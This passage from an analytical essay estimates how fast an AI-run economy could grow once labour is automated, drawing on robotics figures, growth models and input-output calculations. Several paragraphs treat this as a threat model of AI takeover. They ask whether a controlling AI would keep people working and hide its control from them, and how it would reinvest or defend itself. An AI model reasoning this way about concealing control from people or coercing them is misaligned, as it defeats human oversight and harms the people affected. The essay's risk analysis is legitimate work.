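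In the model, the number of robots grows from almost nothing to about 20 million in four years, and to hundreds of millions by the eighth year if factories run day and night. Cotra puts current humanoid production at roughly 10,000 a year. Starting from that rate, manufacturers would have to raise annual output more than sixfold every year to make 20 million humanoids in four years.

Industrial robots provide a much larger base. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counted about 540,000 new industrial robots in 2024 and about 4.7 million in use. If production doubled every year, the next four years would add about 16 million, bringing the total to nearly 21 million. The model's robot numbers therefore look less extreme the more jobs an AI could do with fixed arms and other simple machines. It could probably do most factory work that way, but much less of the work in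 mines or on power lines.

The research organisation Epoch AI studied the suppliers of humanoid components and found that production of 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 was plausible if demand surged. The million robots a month in *AI 2027*, or 12 million a year, would fall within that range, though not all of them are humanoids.

### Whether chips would hold up the rest

Robots also need computers to control them. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes a feedback loop in which robots mine the raw materials for chips, then build and run the chip factories. The new chips allow developers to train better AI systems, which design better robots. A slow step anywhere in this loop slows all of it.

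Binder does not expect chips to be the bottleneck, because robots and chips together make up a small part of an automated economy's output, and even a tenfold increase in their cost would barely change its growth rate. A critic of his calculations objected that more spending might not speed up such a complicated industry, where new equipment takes a long time to arrive, and that the shortage might appear only after several doublings. Binder replied that manufacturers could make up for long delays by building more capacity at once. He also accepted that his model might miss a chip shortage if it groups chipmaking with other industries, as the 71-sector version does by including it in electronics.

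The number of chips the robots would need depends mostly on how much computing it takes to replace a person. Binder uses an estimate of one petaflop per second (a million billion calculations a second) for the human brain. At that rate, 20 million robots working at the same time would need about 670,000 servers with eight AI chips each, costing roughly $180 billion, which a large economy could afford. But plausible estimates for the brain span four orders of magnitude. If each robot needed a hundred times as much computing, the 20 million robots would need more than 500 million chips, and the critic would probably be right.

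Skill could be as scarce as equipment. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left behind only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because thousands of specialists have unwritten knowledge of particular machines. Cotra expects companies to train AI systems on this knowledge because it would be profitable, and she thinks very capable systems could work out the rest by trial and error. Her answer depends on having time to train and experiment while the specialists are still there.

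### If the workforce disappears too early

Cotra and Lee both think AI now depends on a very large number of people. Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions to sustain today's AI systems, but says nobody has mapped the supply chain in enough detail to know. The number matters because an AI that needed only a thousand people could rely on a few willing helpers, or force a small group to work. Lee doubts the number could fall that low while people still do some of the jobs, because those jobs are spread across so many places. If a mine in Chile needs a person for one task in a hundred, that person has to be there.

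In Binder's equation, losing the human economy removes the outside investment *sY*, so the autonomous sector has to grow from the machines it already has. If these were worth 1 per cent of the capital needed to match today's output and grew at 0.6 a year, they would reach that level in a little under eight years. Losing the investment would therefore seriously delay the sector's growth but not prevent it.

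The loss of an essential input would be much worse. The growth rate in the equation holds only if machines can make everything the sector uses. If a certain kind of pump or chipmaking tool still needed people to repair it, the actual rate would fall below zero once the spares ran out. The AI could keep running for a time on stockpiles and on computers and machinery that people no longer used, but it would have to learn the missing skills before its equipment wore out.

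After a takeover, an AI could be in more danger with hostile survivors than with no survivors. Power lines, pipelines and mines are hard to guard, and guarding them would take robots away from building. Forced workers would also be less likely to follow instructions well, which would undermine the productivity gains that Forethought expects from having AI direct human workers. An AI that took control before it was self-sufficient would therefore have good reason to keep people fed, paid and at work, and perhaps to hide from them that it was in control.

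## Why growth models predict acceleration once labour is automated

An economy that could run without people would also escape the main limit on growth in standard economic theory. That theory usually starts from a production function, a formula for how much an economy can make with the machines and workers it has:

*Y* = *A* · *K*^*a* · *L*^(1−*a*)

Here *Y* is annual output, *K* is capital (machines and buildings), *L* is the number of workers and *A* is the level of technology. The exponent *a* is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1 per cent. It also equals capital owners' share of income, which is about a third.

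Doubling both machines and workers doubles output, but doubling the machines alone raises it by only 26 per cent, because 2^(1/3) is 1.26. The next doubling takes twice as many new machines and again raises output by 26 per cent, while the number of worn-out machines to replace also doubles each time.

*Past Automation and Future A.I.*, by the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), uses round figures for the United States. Capital is worth 2.5 years of output, people invest 20 per cent of output, and 5 per cent of capital wears out each year. Investment therefore adds 8 per cent to capital each year and wear removes 5 per cent, so capital grows by 3 per cent. If technology and the workforce stood still, growth would slow and then stop once capital reached four years of output, because investment would only replace what wore out. By then capital would have doubled and output would have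 risen by about a quarter. Even if people invested everything they made, output would end up at less than three times today's level.

### Machines in place of workers

Now suppose that robots and computers can do every job, and that making one takes a fixed amount of output. The economy can then manufacture its own workforce. Doubling capital doubles everything that production needs, so output is proportional to capital, *Y* = *AK*. If the economy reinvests a share *s* of output and a fraction δ of capital wears out each year, capital grows at the rate

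*g* = *sA* − δ

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review revised in September 2025, interprets *A* here as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. With the American figures, *A* is 1/2.5, or 0.4. At a saving rate of 20 per cent, growth is 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 3 per cent a year, the same rate as before, but it no longer fades. If the economy reinvests everything, growth is 35 per cent a year and output doubles every two years.

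In this example, automation lets heavy saving raise the growth rate indefinitely, where previously it would have done so only briefly. Automation alone does not speed up growth. Trammell and Korinek still expect a dramatic acceleration unless saving is negligible or machines reproduce very slowly. They leave open whether automation would raise or lower the saving rate, but point out that firms gain more from improving machines once labour is no longer a bottleneck. If *A* rises steadily, so does the growth rate, and growth becomes faster than exponential.

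Growth could accelerate even if machines did not replace people everywhere. Trammell and Korinek describe a case in which machines make all the machines but people still help to make consumer goods. Capital can then grow at 35 per cent a year while consumption grows at about a third of that rate, or hardly at all if machines are poor substitutes for people in making consumer goods. An AI that wanted factories but not consumer goods would have to automate only the making of machines and everything that supplies it.

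Much of this reasoning goes back to Robin Hanson's 2001 paper *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. According to Trammell and Korinek, Hanson saw that rising wages could bring about full automation even if robots never improved. A robot that costs ten times as much as the worker it replaces is not worth using today, but if wages rose by 2 per cent a year and the robot's cost stayed the same, it would break even after about 115 years.

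They also follow Hanson in adding land, their term for a resource that nobody can manufacture. Natural resources earn less than 5 per cent of income, so capital's exponent under full automation would be about 0.95. In the long run, output grows at the rate of technological progress divided by one minus that exponent. If technology improves by 1 per cent a year, output grows by 1.5 per cent a year in today's economy and 20 per cent in the automated one.

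But the long run can be very far off. If people went on saving 20 per cent, growth would start at 3 per cent and take more than 90 years to reach 10 per cent. If the economy reinvested everything, growth would start at 35 per cent, above its long-run rate, and after twenty years land would have slowed it only to about 30 per cent. Saving therefore matters much more than land in the first decades.

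Growth without technological progress eventually stops if the exponent on capital is even slightly below one, so some critics dismiss *Y* = *AK* as a knife-edge case. But capital can grow a great deal before that happens. With an exponent of 0.95, no technological progress and full reinvestment, a thousandfold increase in capital would lower growth from 35 to about 23 per cent.

### Research that output can buy

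So far technology has improved at a fixed rate, or not at all. In the usual model of research, its growth rate is proportional to

*R*^λ / *A*^β

where *R* is research effort. The exponent λ shows how much extra researchers add, given that they duplicate one another's work and wait for one another's results. The exponent β shows how quickly ideas get harder to find. The ratio λ/β measures the returns to research, and the best-known estimate for the United States, by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, is about a third. At that ratio, a tenfold increase in research effort eventually doubles the level of technology.

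As long as researchers are people, their number depends on population. If machines do the research, higher output can fund more of it, which can raise output further. If λ is 1 and β is 3, a 1 per cent improvement in technology makes ideas 3 per cent harder to find. In an economy that still needs human workers to produce things, output and research effort eventually rise by only 1.5 per cent, so progress slows. If machines also do the production, with an exponent of 0.95 on capital, output and research effort eventually rise by 20 per cent, which far outweighs the added difficulty, and growth speeds up.

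Growth accelerates if λ/(1−*a*) > β, or equivalently if *a* + λ/β > 1. This sum is about two thirds today and would be almost 1.3 with automated production. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, 2023) uses returns to research of 0.32, so the exponent on inputs that an economy can accumulate needs to be only 0.68. Growth could therefore accelerate even if production depended substantially on land and other fixed resources. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Tom Davidson, 2021) makes a similar case. Both papers call growth explosive when world output rises by 30 per cent a year, which means doubling in a little over two and a half years. The one-year doubling in *AI 2027* is well beyond that threshold.

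Automating production alone therefore makes fast growth possible for as long as resources last, on fairly weak assumptions, while automating research alone might not change the long-run growth rate much. Trammell and Korinek assume that machines complement workers more strongly than the formula above allows. In that case, automating research while people still did the producing would accelerate growth only if a stricter condition held, λ/β > 1.

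The evidence on that test is mixed. The estimate of a third clearly fails it. Another estimate, which accounts for the fall in researchers' average ability as more people enter the profession, is about 0.6. But Trammell and Korinek derive a ratio of about 5 for semiconductors and more than 1 for AI software, assuming that these fields don't benefit from progress elsewhere. That assumption is doubtful for chipmaking, which depends on optics, chemistry and precision machinery.

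Even if the test failed, a temporary burst of research would be possible. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers if the software were as efficient as the brain. That is roughly the number of human researchers in the world, and the stock of chips has been doubling every ten months. Such a burst could produce the robots that automate production, and those robots would lead to the lasting acceleration.

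When the condition does hold, output in the model becomes infinite at a finite date. No real economy could do that, so the result shows only that the model is incomplete. Trammell and Korinek point out that if there are a finite number of technologies to discover, β must eventually rise without limit and progress must end.

### The weak-link objection

In all these models machines take over every task, or at least every task that matters. Jones and Tonetti ask what happens while some tasks still need people. They describe output with a constant-elasticity function:

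*Y* = [sum over all tasks of (task output)^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The elasticity σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, the economy needs some of every task, and a task that stays scarce, called a weak link, limits total output however abundant the others become. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3.

Suppose that people do all tasks at first, and that machines then perform 95 per cent of them in unlimited quantities. Because the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, those tasks drop out of the sum, and only the other 5 per cent determine output. The rise in output is

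(1/0.05)^(σ/(1−σ)) = 20^0.43 ≈ 3.6

Unlimited amounts of almost everything would make the economy less than four times as large. With σ at 0.5, the rise would be twentyfold.

This calculation leaves the displaced workers idle. If they all moved to the remaining tasks, each of those tasks would have twenty times as much labour, and output would rise about 72-fold. But Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines already did 81 per cent of tasks in 2023, and from that starting point their model gives an eight- or ninefold rise. After that, growth falls to the rate at which people get better at the last few tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume to be 0.5 per cent a year. Economists call this the cost disease. As machines make everything else cheap, spending shifts to the work that nobody has learned to speed up, such as running a kindergarten class or rewiring an old building.

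Historical data give the argument some support. Jones and Tonetti split productivity growth into a baseline and a bonus from machines improving faster than people. They estimate that in American private business, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. The bonus applies only to the share of income that goes to capital, so they ask what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had taken over no new tasks. As the tasks machines already did became cheap, capital's share would have fallen to almost nothing by 2023, instead of the actual 42 per cent, and the bonus would have vanished with it. This would have removed 87 per cent of productivity growth between 1950 and 2023. Productivity would have risen by about 12 per cent instead of more than doubling.

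The figure of 87 per cent depends heavily on σ. It falls to 57 per cent if σ is 0.1 and rises to 134 per cent if σ is 0.5, which would mean that productivity had fallen. It also depends on how quickly machines took over tasks, which Jones and Tonetti measured by asking ChatGPT to list each industry's tasks and judge how far machines did them in each decade. If the true pace were half as fast, the estimated gap between machines and people would shrink from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the result would largely disappear. The paper is a preliminary draft. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk the two gave a month earlier, attributes only around half of past growth to automation.

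The evidence that σ is below 1 is stronger. Computing power has grown enormously since 2000, yet the share of American business income that pays for computers has fallen from about 4.3 to 3.0 per cent. If computing could easily replace other inputs, that share should have risen.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate future growth as machines take over tasks in research as well as production. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 per cent by 2040 and output becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. In both cases, growth explodes only after machines have taken over the last weak links.

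### Replies to the objection

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces most of the disagreement about AI and growth to these weak links. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, Binder responds that forecasting slow growth amounts to forecasting that full automation will not happen. He accepts that this forecast may be right, but calls it a claim about technology rather than economics. Jones and Tonetti's simulations largely support his argument, since their simulated economy also explodes once machines can do everything.

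Binder's input-output model in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* allows no substitution between inputs. A tonne of steel always takes the same ore, power and machinery, so every input is a weak link in the strictest sense. The modelled economy can still double in about a year, because machines can make more of every input. Complementary tasks hold growth back only when the economy cannot expand one of them.

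Defenders of the objection can answer that new tasks keep appearing, as jobs such as web developer did. Trammell and Korinek accept that this could make full automation further away than today's lists of tasks suggest. But they argue that people have a finite set of physical and mental abilities, so machines that matched all these abilities could do any new job a person could. This seems right about ability, but it does not cover services that customers want a person to provide.

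Economic data so far show no sign of this acceleration. Trammell and Korinek find that growth has not risen and that computers' share of the economy is not growing rapidly. They add that such figures would give little warning of a growth explosion led by research.

The weak-link objection is therefore a strong argument about timing, and it gives economists good reason to doubt that growth would explode in an economy with 95 per cent of its tasks automated. The objection is much weaker after a takeover by an AI that no longer needs people, because such an AI can, by assumption, do or do without every task that once required them.

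### Growth that follows computing power

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) presents a model in which only some tasks are weak links. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy, has to expand for the economy to keep growing. Supplementary work, which might include hospitality or literature, can stay fixed without limiting growth. In the model, computers can do every kind of work with a finite amount of computation, and the supply of computing power grows without limit.

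In this economy, computers eventually take on all the bottleneck work, though people may go on doing some of it too. Before that point, human skill and computing power multiply each other, so a shortage of skill limits the value of more chips. Afterwards they simply add up:

output = *A* × (computing power + the computing power that people's work saves) + supplementary work left to people

Output then grows at the same rate as computing power. A worker earns at most what it would cost to do the same job by computer, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. The model also covers physical work if "computing power" includes the energy that machines use.

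If computers do the research too, output grows 1 + 1/β times as fast as computing power. With β at 3, output would double every year and a half if computing power doubled every two years. Restrepo concludes that this can sustain exponential growth but does not lead to an infinite explosion.

That conclusion depends on the assumption that computing power grows at a given rate, whatever happens to the rest of the economy. But chips and power stations are products too. If the economy spends a fixed share of its output on them, the equation becomes *Y* = *AK* again, and with automated research, growth accelerates for any value of β. The model can be used to calculate the growth that would follow from a given expansion of computing power, but not how fast an AI could expand it.

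A takeover might change what counts as a bottleneck. Restrepo lists feeding and sheltering people as bottleneck work, because it is hard to imagine a human economy growing without them. For an AI indifferent to human welfare, that work would not even count as supplementary.

### Brakes that a takeover could release

Some forces that slow growth depend on people buying, selling and making the rules. Trammell and Korinek report a list of jobs for which people may prefer human workers even after full automation, including childcare, sport, religious services and oversight of AI. In a human economy, spending could shift towards these services and keep measured growth low. An AI in control would have no reason to let these preferences limit factory building.

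Wages would also matter less. In Hanson's account, firms build robots only once labour is expensive enough. An AI that wanted to do without people could build robots earlier and accept the cost.

Competition between inventors can also slow growth. A firm pays for research because a better product earns profits until a rival overtakes it. If progress became very fast, each invention would earn profits only briefly, so firms would invest less in research. Trammell and Korinek note that in some models this prevents explosive growth even when machines do all the research. A single AI that kept the benefits of every invention would not face this problem, but several competing AIs might.

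Regulation, or at least the kind that protects people, could also disappear. How much this would speed up growth is uncertain. In his interview with Moorhouse, Binder defends roughly annual doubling even under heavy regulation.

However, a single AI that took over would have no competitors pushing it to grow fast, so it could build as slowly as it liked. Binder argues that competition makes restraint unstable. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* gives the example of two countries of equal size whose economies could each grow at 0.8 a year. If one reinvests everything and the other only half, the first produces about twice as much as the second after two years, so rival states might feel forced to match each other.

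### Brakes that would remain

Experiments take time even when AIs run them. If a test of how a material ages lasts a year, a million virtual researchers can start a million tests at once, but none can begin the follow-up until the year is over. Trammell and Korinek describe models in which this delay caps the speed of technological progress. They also suggest that useful research may need data from real production, which accumulates only as fast as the economy operates. Such a cap would prevent the research loop from accelerating indefinitely, but it would not stop an AI from building more of the machines it already knew how to make.

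Construction time affects even that. If new capital starts work only after a delay of τ years, the growth rate in the simple automated economy has to satisfy

*g* + δ = *sA* · e^(−*g*τ)

With *A* at 0.4 and full reinvestment, a one-year delay lowers growth from 35 to 26 per cent, and a two-year delay lowers it to 21. The same delay lowers growth more in a faster-growing economy, because unfinished factories tie up resources that could have multiplied in the meantime. If *A* were 0.8, a one-year delay would cut growth from 75 to 46 per cent. An AI could shorten some delays with better planning and round-the-clock work, but it would still have to wait for concrete to set.

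Natural resources could also limit growth. Land hardly slowed the economy in the earlier example because the formula let machines substitute for it fairly easily. Trammell and Korinek also consider a harsher case, in which production always needs resources in roughly fixed proportions. In the long run, output can then grow only as fast as better technology raises the amount produced from each unit of resources, however many machines there are. They do not expect growth to reach this limit soon. Studies of energy find little room to substitute other inputs for it over a few years and much more over longer periods, so an economy that doubled every year would have less time to adapt than any before it.

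### How much the ruler reinvests

Growth in all these models depends on how much output goes back into production. Economists treat this choice with the Ramsey rule, named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey. A ruler can use a unit of output now or invest it at a return *r* and have e^(*rt*) units after *t* years. The ruler has the balance right when moving a little more output in either direction would bring no gain, which happens when consumption grows at the rate

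*g* = (*r* − ρ)/η

The discount rate ρ measures impatience. At 10 per cent, a benefit next year counts about a tenth less than the same benefit now. The other parameter, η, measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as consumption rises. For an AI, consumption means anything it values for its own sake rather than as a way to produce more, such as running simulations it enjoys.

In a fully automated economy with fixed technology, *r* equals the maximum growth rate, and the economy grows at the rate *g*. The ruler reinvests *g*/*r* of the output left after replacing worn-out capital. The table uses the maximum growth rate of 0.59 from *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*.

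| Discount rate ρ | η | Share reinvested | Growth rate | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1 | 98% | 0.58 | 1.2 years |
| 10% | 1 | 83% | 0.49 | 1.4 years |
| 10% | 1.5 | 55% | 0.33 | 2.1 years |
| 30% | 1.5 | 33% | 0.19 | 3.6 years |
| 1% | 2 | 49% | 0.29 | 2.4 years |

Binder estimates that human saving would lower growth from 0.59 to 0.32, which is close to the third row. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* cites estimates of η between about 1 and 2, all of which come from studying people or asking economists.

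Patience raises reinvestment, but not always to the maximum. With η at 2, even an almost perfectly patient ruler consumes half of what it could reinvest, because it expects to be far richer later and would gain little from adding to that wealth. An AI might instead care equally about every additional unit of whatever it wanted. In that case η would be zero, and the AI would reinvest everything as long as the return exceeded its discount rate.

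The discount rate also includes the risk of losing everything. An otherwise patient AI that expected a 30 per cent chance each year of being overthrown would discount the future almost as steeply as the ruler in the fourth row, or more steeply if the danger grew. It could consume more while it had the chance or put the output into defences, and either would slow the growth of its factories equally.

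## How fast machines could copy an industrial economy with known methods

Even if a ruler reinvested everything, its economy could grow no faster than its machines could make more machines. The growth models above express this limit as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. But building any machine requires other kinds of machines. A lathe needs steel, the steel mill needs ore and power, and the power station needs parts cut on a lathe. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how fast such a loop can expand, and Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, bases his growth rates on that method.

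### A two-industry example

Take an economy that makes only steel and machines, and has no workers. Each industry has a fixed recipe:

| Needed for a yearly output of | 1 tonne of steel | 1 machine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steel used up | 0.2 tonnes | 0.4 tonnes |
| Machines in place | 2 | 1 |
| Machines that wear out each year | 0.2 | 0.1 |

In a larger economy each row of this table becomes a grid of numbers, or matrix, with an entry for every product and every industry. The input matrix *U* holds what production uses up, the capital matrix *B* holds the equipment that must be in place, and the depreciation matrix *D* holds what wears out. If *x* is the list of yearly outputs, and nobody consumes anything, then balanced growth at a rate *g* requires

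*x* = *Ux* + *Dx* + *gBx*

Output has to cover the inputs that production uses up, replacements for worn-out equipment, and the extra equipment needed for growth. The Von Neumann growth rate is the largest growth rate, *g*, at which output can still cover all three for every industry.

In the example, 200 machines in the steel mill make 100 tonnes a year, of which the mill uses 20. The other 80 tonnes are enough for 200 new machines, and a workshop needs 200 machines of its own to make that many in a year. So the economy has 400 machines and makes 200 more each year. Forty of the new machines replace worn-out ones, which leaves a net gain of 160. Growth is 160/400, or 0.4 a year, and the economy doubles every 1.7 years.

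This rate depends on dividing the machines between the mill and the workshop in the right proportions. With 300 machines in the mill and 100 in the workshop, the workshop could make only 100 machines a year, and steel would pile up. With 100 in the mill and 300 in the workshop, there would be only enough steel for 100 machines a year. In both cases, 40 of the new machines would replace old ones and 60 would add to the total, so the economy would grow at 15 per cent a year until enough new machines had gone to whichever site was short of them.

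If every industry depends on every other, at least indirectly, the Perron–Frobenius theorem on matrices without negative entries guarantees a single best set of proportions. *Input-Output Models in Economics*, a page of notes, uses the theorem to argue that an economy with fixed recipes should settle into one set of proportions by itself. The economy might then grow, stand still or shrink. The steel and machine economy would shrink if more than half its machines wore out each year.

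### The American figures

Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* fills in these matrices for 398 American industries in 2017, the year of the latest detailed tables. Other government records show what buildings and equipment each industry owns and how fast they wear out. Binder adds the roads, water systems and public power stations that firms use without owning, which raises the total value of capital from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion. The calculation includes restaurants and clothes shops only to the extent that other industries buy from them.

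The tables contain no robots, so Binder adds robot making and data centres as industries. He then gives every existing industry the machines it would need to replace its workers. A $30,000 robot working around the clock does the work of about four full-time employees, who together would cost $280,000 a year. Replacing a dollar of yearly physical labour therefore takes about ten cents' worth of robot.

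Replacing any worker, manual or not, also takes computing power. A server with eight AI chips costs about $425,000, including its share of the building, cooling and power supply. If matching a brain takes one petaflop per second and people work 2,000 hours a year, the server can replace about 130 workers. That is five cents' worth of data centre for each dollar of yearly labour.

The growth rate depends heavily on how many hours the equipment runs:

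| How plants run | Growth per year if labour costs nothing | With robots and computing at the central cost | With robots and computing at ten times that cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As they do now | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| At full capacity within present shifts | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Around the clock, with realistic stops | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Every hour of every week | 1.38 | 1.26 | 0.69 |

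Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the last two rows, since robots don't need shifts but furnaces still have to cool and cutting tools still wear out. He calls the third row "emergency utilization" because it resembles wartime operation. With robots and computing included, that row gives a growth rate of 0.79 a year, or a doubling every ten and a half months, without allowing for worse ore or construction time. Harder use might wear equipment out sooner, but he estimates this would lower the emergency rate by only about 2.5 percentage points.

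In an economy growing at the maximum rate, construction, machinery, metals, metal products, vehicles and electronics would account for more than three fifths of output, compared with about a tenth today. Machinery alone would rise from 1 to 17 per cent. This shift would take years, but Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* shows that the long-run growth rate does not depend on how much outside investment the machine economy receives.

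### Costlier robots, ore and electricity

Binder's claim that growth would barely change if robots and chips cost ten times as much conflicts with his table. At emergency utilization, the tenfold increase lowers the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.46 per year, so doubling takes a year and a half. Robots and data centres make up about 2 per cent of output in the central case, but at ten times the cost they would take the equivalent of about a fifth. His broader argument still holds, because growth would be far faster than any in history.

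Growth would also push mining into poorer deposits, where each tonne of metal takes more digging and equipment. Binder estimates that over the first several doublings, mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc would need two to three times as much capital per tonne, and iron mines about one and a half times. Metal mining is such a small industry that this would take only about 0.02 off the growth rate. Oil and gas extraction is much larger. If all extraction, including fuels, needed twice as much capital, the growth rate would fall to 0.70, and if it needed ten times as much, to 0.32.

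Oil would be the first serious shortage, because building enough capital for an economy four times the size would use up most of the remaining oil. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate, so Binder also models an economy that runs entirely on electricity. At costs expected for 2030, nuclear power gives a growth rate of 0.50, and solar panels with four hours of battery storage give 0.45. When a reader objected that four hours of storage would not make solar power reliable, Binder agreed and added that batteries can be expensive. Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* treats the energy needed to make the panels as a separate limit on growth.

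His headline rate leaves out much of this slowdown. He doubles the capital needs of extraction to allow for both poorer ore and the loss of fossil fuels, which gives a growth rate of 0.70, well above either of his estimates for an electric economy. Construction time then lowers this to the headline 0.59. The same delays would lower the solar figure to roughly 0.40, a doubling every 1.7 years instead of 1.2. This seems the fairer estimate for an economy that has given up fossil fuels. In an essay for a general audience, Binder similarly puts the doubling time of an electric economy closer to two years than one. An AI that did not care about the climate might burn coal instead, for as long as its machines could tolerate the effects.

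### Construction time

With full reinvestment and no wear, the earlier formula for construction delays becomes simpler. If capital would grow at a rate *a* without any delay, and new machines start work *T* years after the economy sets aside the output for them, then

*g* = *a* e^(−*gT*)

The last factor appears because the machines that start work today come from the smaller economy of *T* years ago. With a half-year delay and *a* equal to 1, the economy grows at about 0.70 a year. Growth rises only to 2.65 when *a* is 10 and to 5.7 when *a* is 100.

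At high speeds, shortening the delay therefore helps more than improving the machines. When *a* is 1, doubling *a* raises growth to 1.13, while halving the delay raises it to 0.82. When *a* is 10, doubling *a* raises growth to 3.5, while halving the delay raises it to 3.8.

Delays matter less at the rates in Part 1. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, though most factories take one to two years. The average delay is about half the construction time, because the first materials are tied up for the whole project and the last ones for almost none of it. Binder assumes an average delay of six months for buildings, which corresponds to a one-year project, and one month for equipment. Raising the average delay for buildings to two years would, by itself, lower the 0.79 only to 0.49.

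### Recipes for an economy with cheap labour

The 2017 recipes suit an economy with expensive workers and cheap borrowing, where it makes sense to buy durable equipment and employ few people. In an automated economy, labour would be cheap and tying up capital for decades would be very costly. In Part 3 of his series, Binder estimates how much faster such an economy could grow if it adjusted its recipes but used only existing or older technology.

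He first gives each industry its own construction delays, assuming that nobody waits for permits and that builders always match the fastest times yet achieved. The delays include production time but not the time an order spends in a queue. A large power transformer, for instance, takes about three months to make, although customers may wait years for one. With these delays, the 2017 recipes give a growth rate of 0.68.

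Binder then removes everything that exists only because people work in the economy, such as offices, drivers' cabs, staff lunches and payroll systems. Growth rises to 0.88, and offices account for the largest savings. He is more confident in this step than in any other.

Binder estimates a smaller gain from better management. In a typical manufacturing industry, a plant at the ninetieth percentile of productivity produces about 50 per cent more from the same inputs than the average plant. He attributes about a third of the spread between plants to causes that an AI could remove, such as poor management. He also assumes that half of the gain would come from saving labour, which would already be cheap.

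Cheaper, shorter-lived equipment could matter more. If the economy doubles every year, it grows about a billionfold over a machine's thirty-year life, so the machine is a negligible part of the total for most of that time. It would be better to build a flimsier machine and spend the savings on more machines, but it is hard to know how flimsy a machine can be. Binder took his limits from Claude, an AI model, which estimated, component by component, how far engineers could cut down each type of equipment. He says these estimates are not based on measurements. An economy full of short-lived equipment would also decay faster if a war or a shortage interrupted its growth.

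Robots and computing would do a worker's job for about 8 per cent of the wage, so firms could use more labour and less machinery. Studies of how readily firms swap one for the other rely on small changes in wages. Binder extrapolates from these studies to a 92 per cent fall in the cost of labour, and warns against taking the results too seriously.

Old factories provide better evidence on this point because they used more labour and less capital. If labour is free, the Von Neumann growth rate of the American economy has more than halved since 1947. Binder therefore lets his automated economy choose among recipes from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017. Only 97 of the 398 industries make products similar enough to their older versions to compare. He can compare some, such as electricity and aluminium, in physical units, but for others he has to use inflation-adjusted sales, which makes the result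 less reliable.

| Recipes | Growth per year | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 recipes with delays for each industry | 0.68 | 12 months |
| The same, without what exists only for human workers | 0.88 | 9 months |
| The same, with better management, shorter-lived equipment and more labour | 1.28 to 1.41 | 6 to 6½ months |
| Human needs removed, plus old recipes for the most comparable goods | 1.12 | 7 months |
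| Human needs removed, plus old recipes for all 97 industries, better management and shorter-lived equipment | 1.69 to 1.84 | 4½ to 5 months |

Binder's central range is 1 to 2 a year, which means doubling in about four to eight months. The evidence is much better for the bottom of this range than for the top. The step he trusts most gives slightly less than 1 by itself. None of his calculations reaches 2, and the ones that come closest rely on both the least comparable products and the guesses about management and equipment.

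He also did not recalculate the effects of resource depletion for the new recipes. In Part 1, switching to solar or nuclear power cut growth by more than a third, and a similar cut would lower the growth rate from 1.7 to about 1.1. Using old recipes is also a practical problem, because the tables record what a steel mill bought in 1947 but not how its workers ran it. A doubling time of about a year therefore has much better support than one of five months.

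### Simpler routes to similar figures

Other writers have reached similar doubling times with much less data. In their research note from Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar start from how fast the stock of robots could grow and how quickly costs fall with experience. Binder lists their estimate as agreeing with his one-year figure. A reader of their note thought it implied growth two to four times slower than in *AI 2027*. Binder also cites Carl Shulman, who argued in 2023 for growth far beyond what most economists expect.

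Davidson and Hadshar use past cost declines to argue that growth would speed up as robots get cheaper. Hardware makers have halved their costs after 1 to 2.5 doublings of production, compared with 2 to 10 doublings in the energy industry and 1 to 10 in the chemical industry. A robot economy also needs power and chemicals, so its overall costs might fall more slowly than the cost of robots.

The whole economy would grow much more slowly than the payback times of robots and servers suggest. A single robot pays for itself in six weeks and a server in about one, and an economy that doubled every six weeks would grow about 400-fold in a year. But a robot pays for itself only if it has machinery to run and materials to work on, and these take much longer to produce. In Binder's calculation, free robots and computing would raise the growth rate only from 0.79 to 0.85.

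The car factory in *AI 2027* makes its own weight in cars within a year, much like the workshop in the two-industry example, whose 200 machines make 200 more each year. But the whole economy in that example takes 1.7 years to double, because half of its machines are in the steel mill and a tenth of all its machines wear out each year. The car comparison leaves out the mills, mines and power stations that supply the factory. It also treats a tonne of car as equivalent to a tonne of furnace or stamping press, which may be harder to make.

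A commenter on Part 3 estimated a doubling time of about a year for a machine shop where people make copies of all its equipment, or about five weeks if everything were five times smaller.

Trammell and Korinek's model that treats all capital as alike gives growth of 35 per cent a year with American figures, compared with Binder's 56 per cent at present working hours. Housing probably explains much of the difference, because it makes up a large share of American capital and a machine economy would not need to build any.

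The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because *AI 2027* largely follows Forethought, Davidson commented on Binder's drafts, and all the estimates for an automated economy assume machines that can do the work. Binder's calculation still adds some evidence, because its data from hundreds of industries could have shown that the loop was much slower.

### Where the calculation could go wrong

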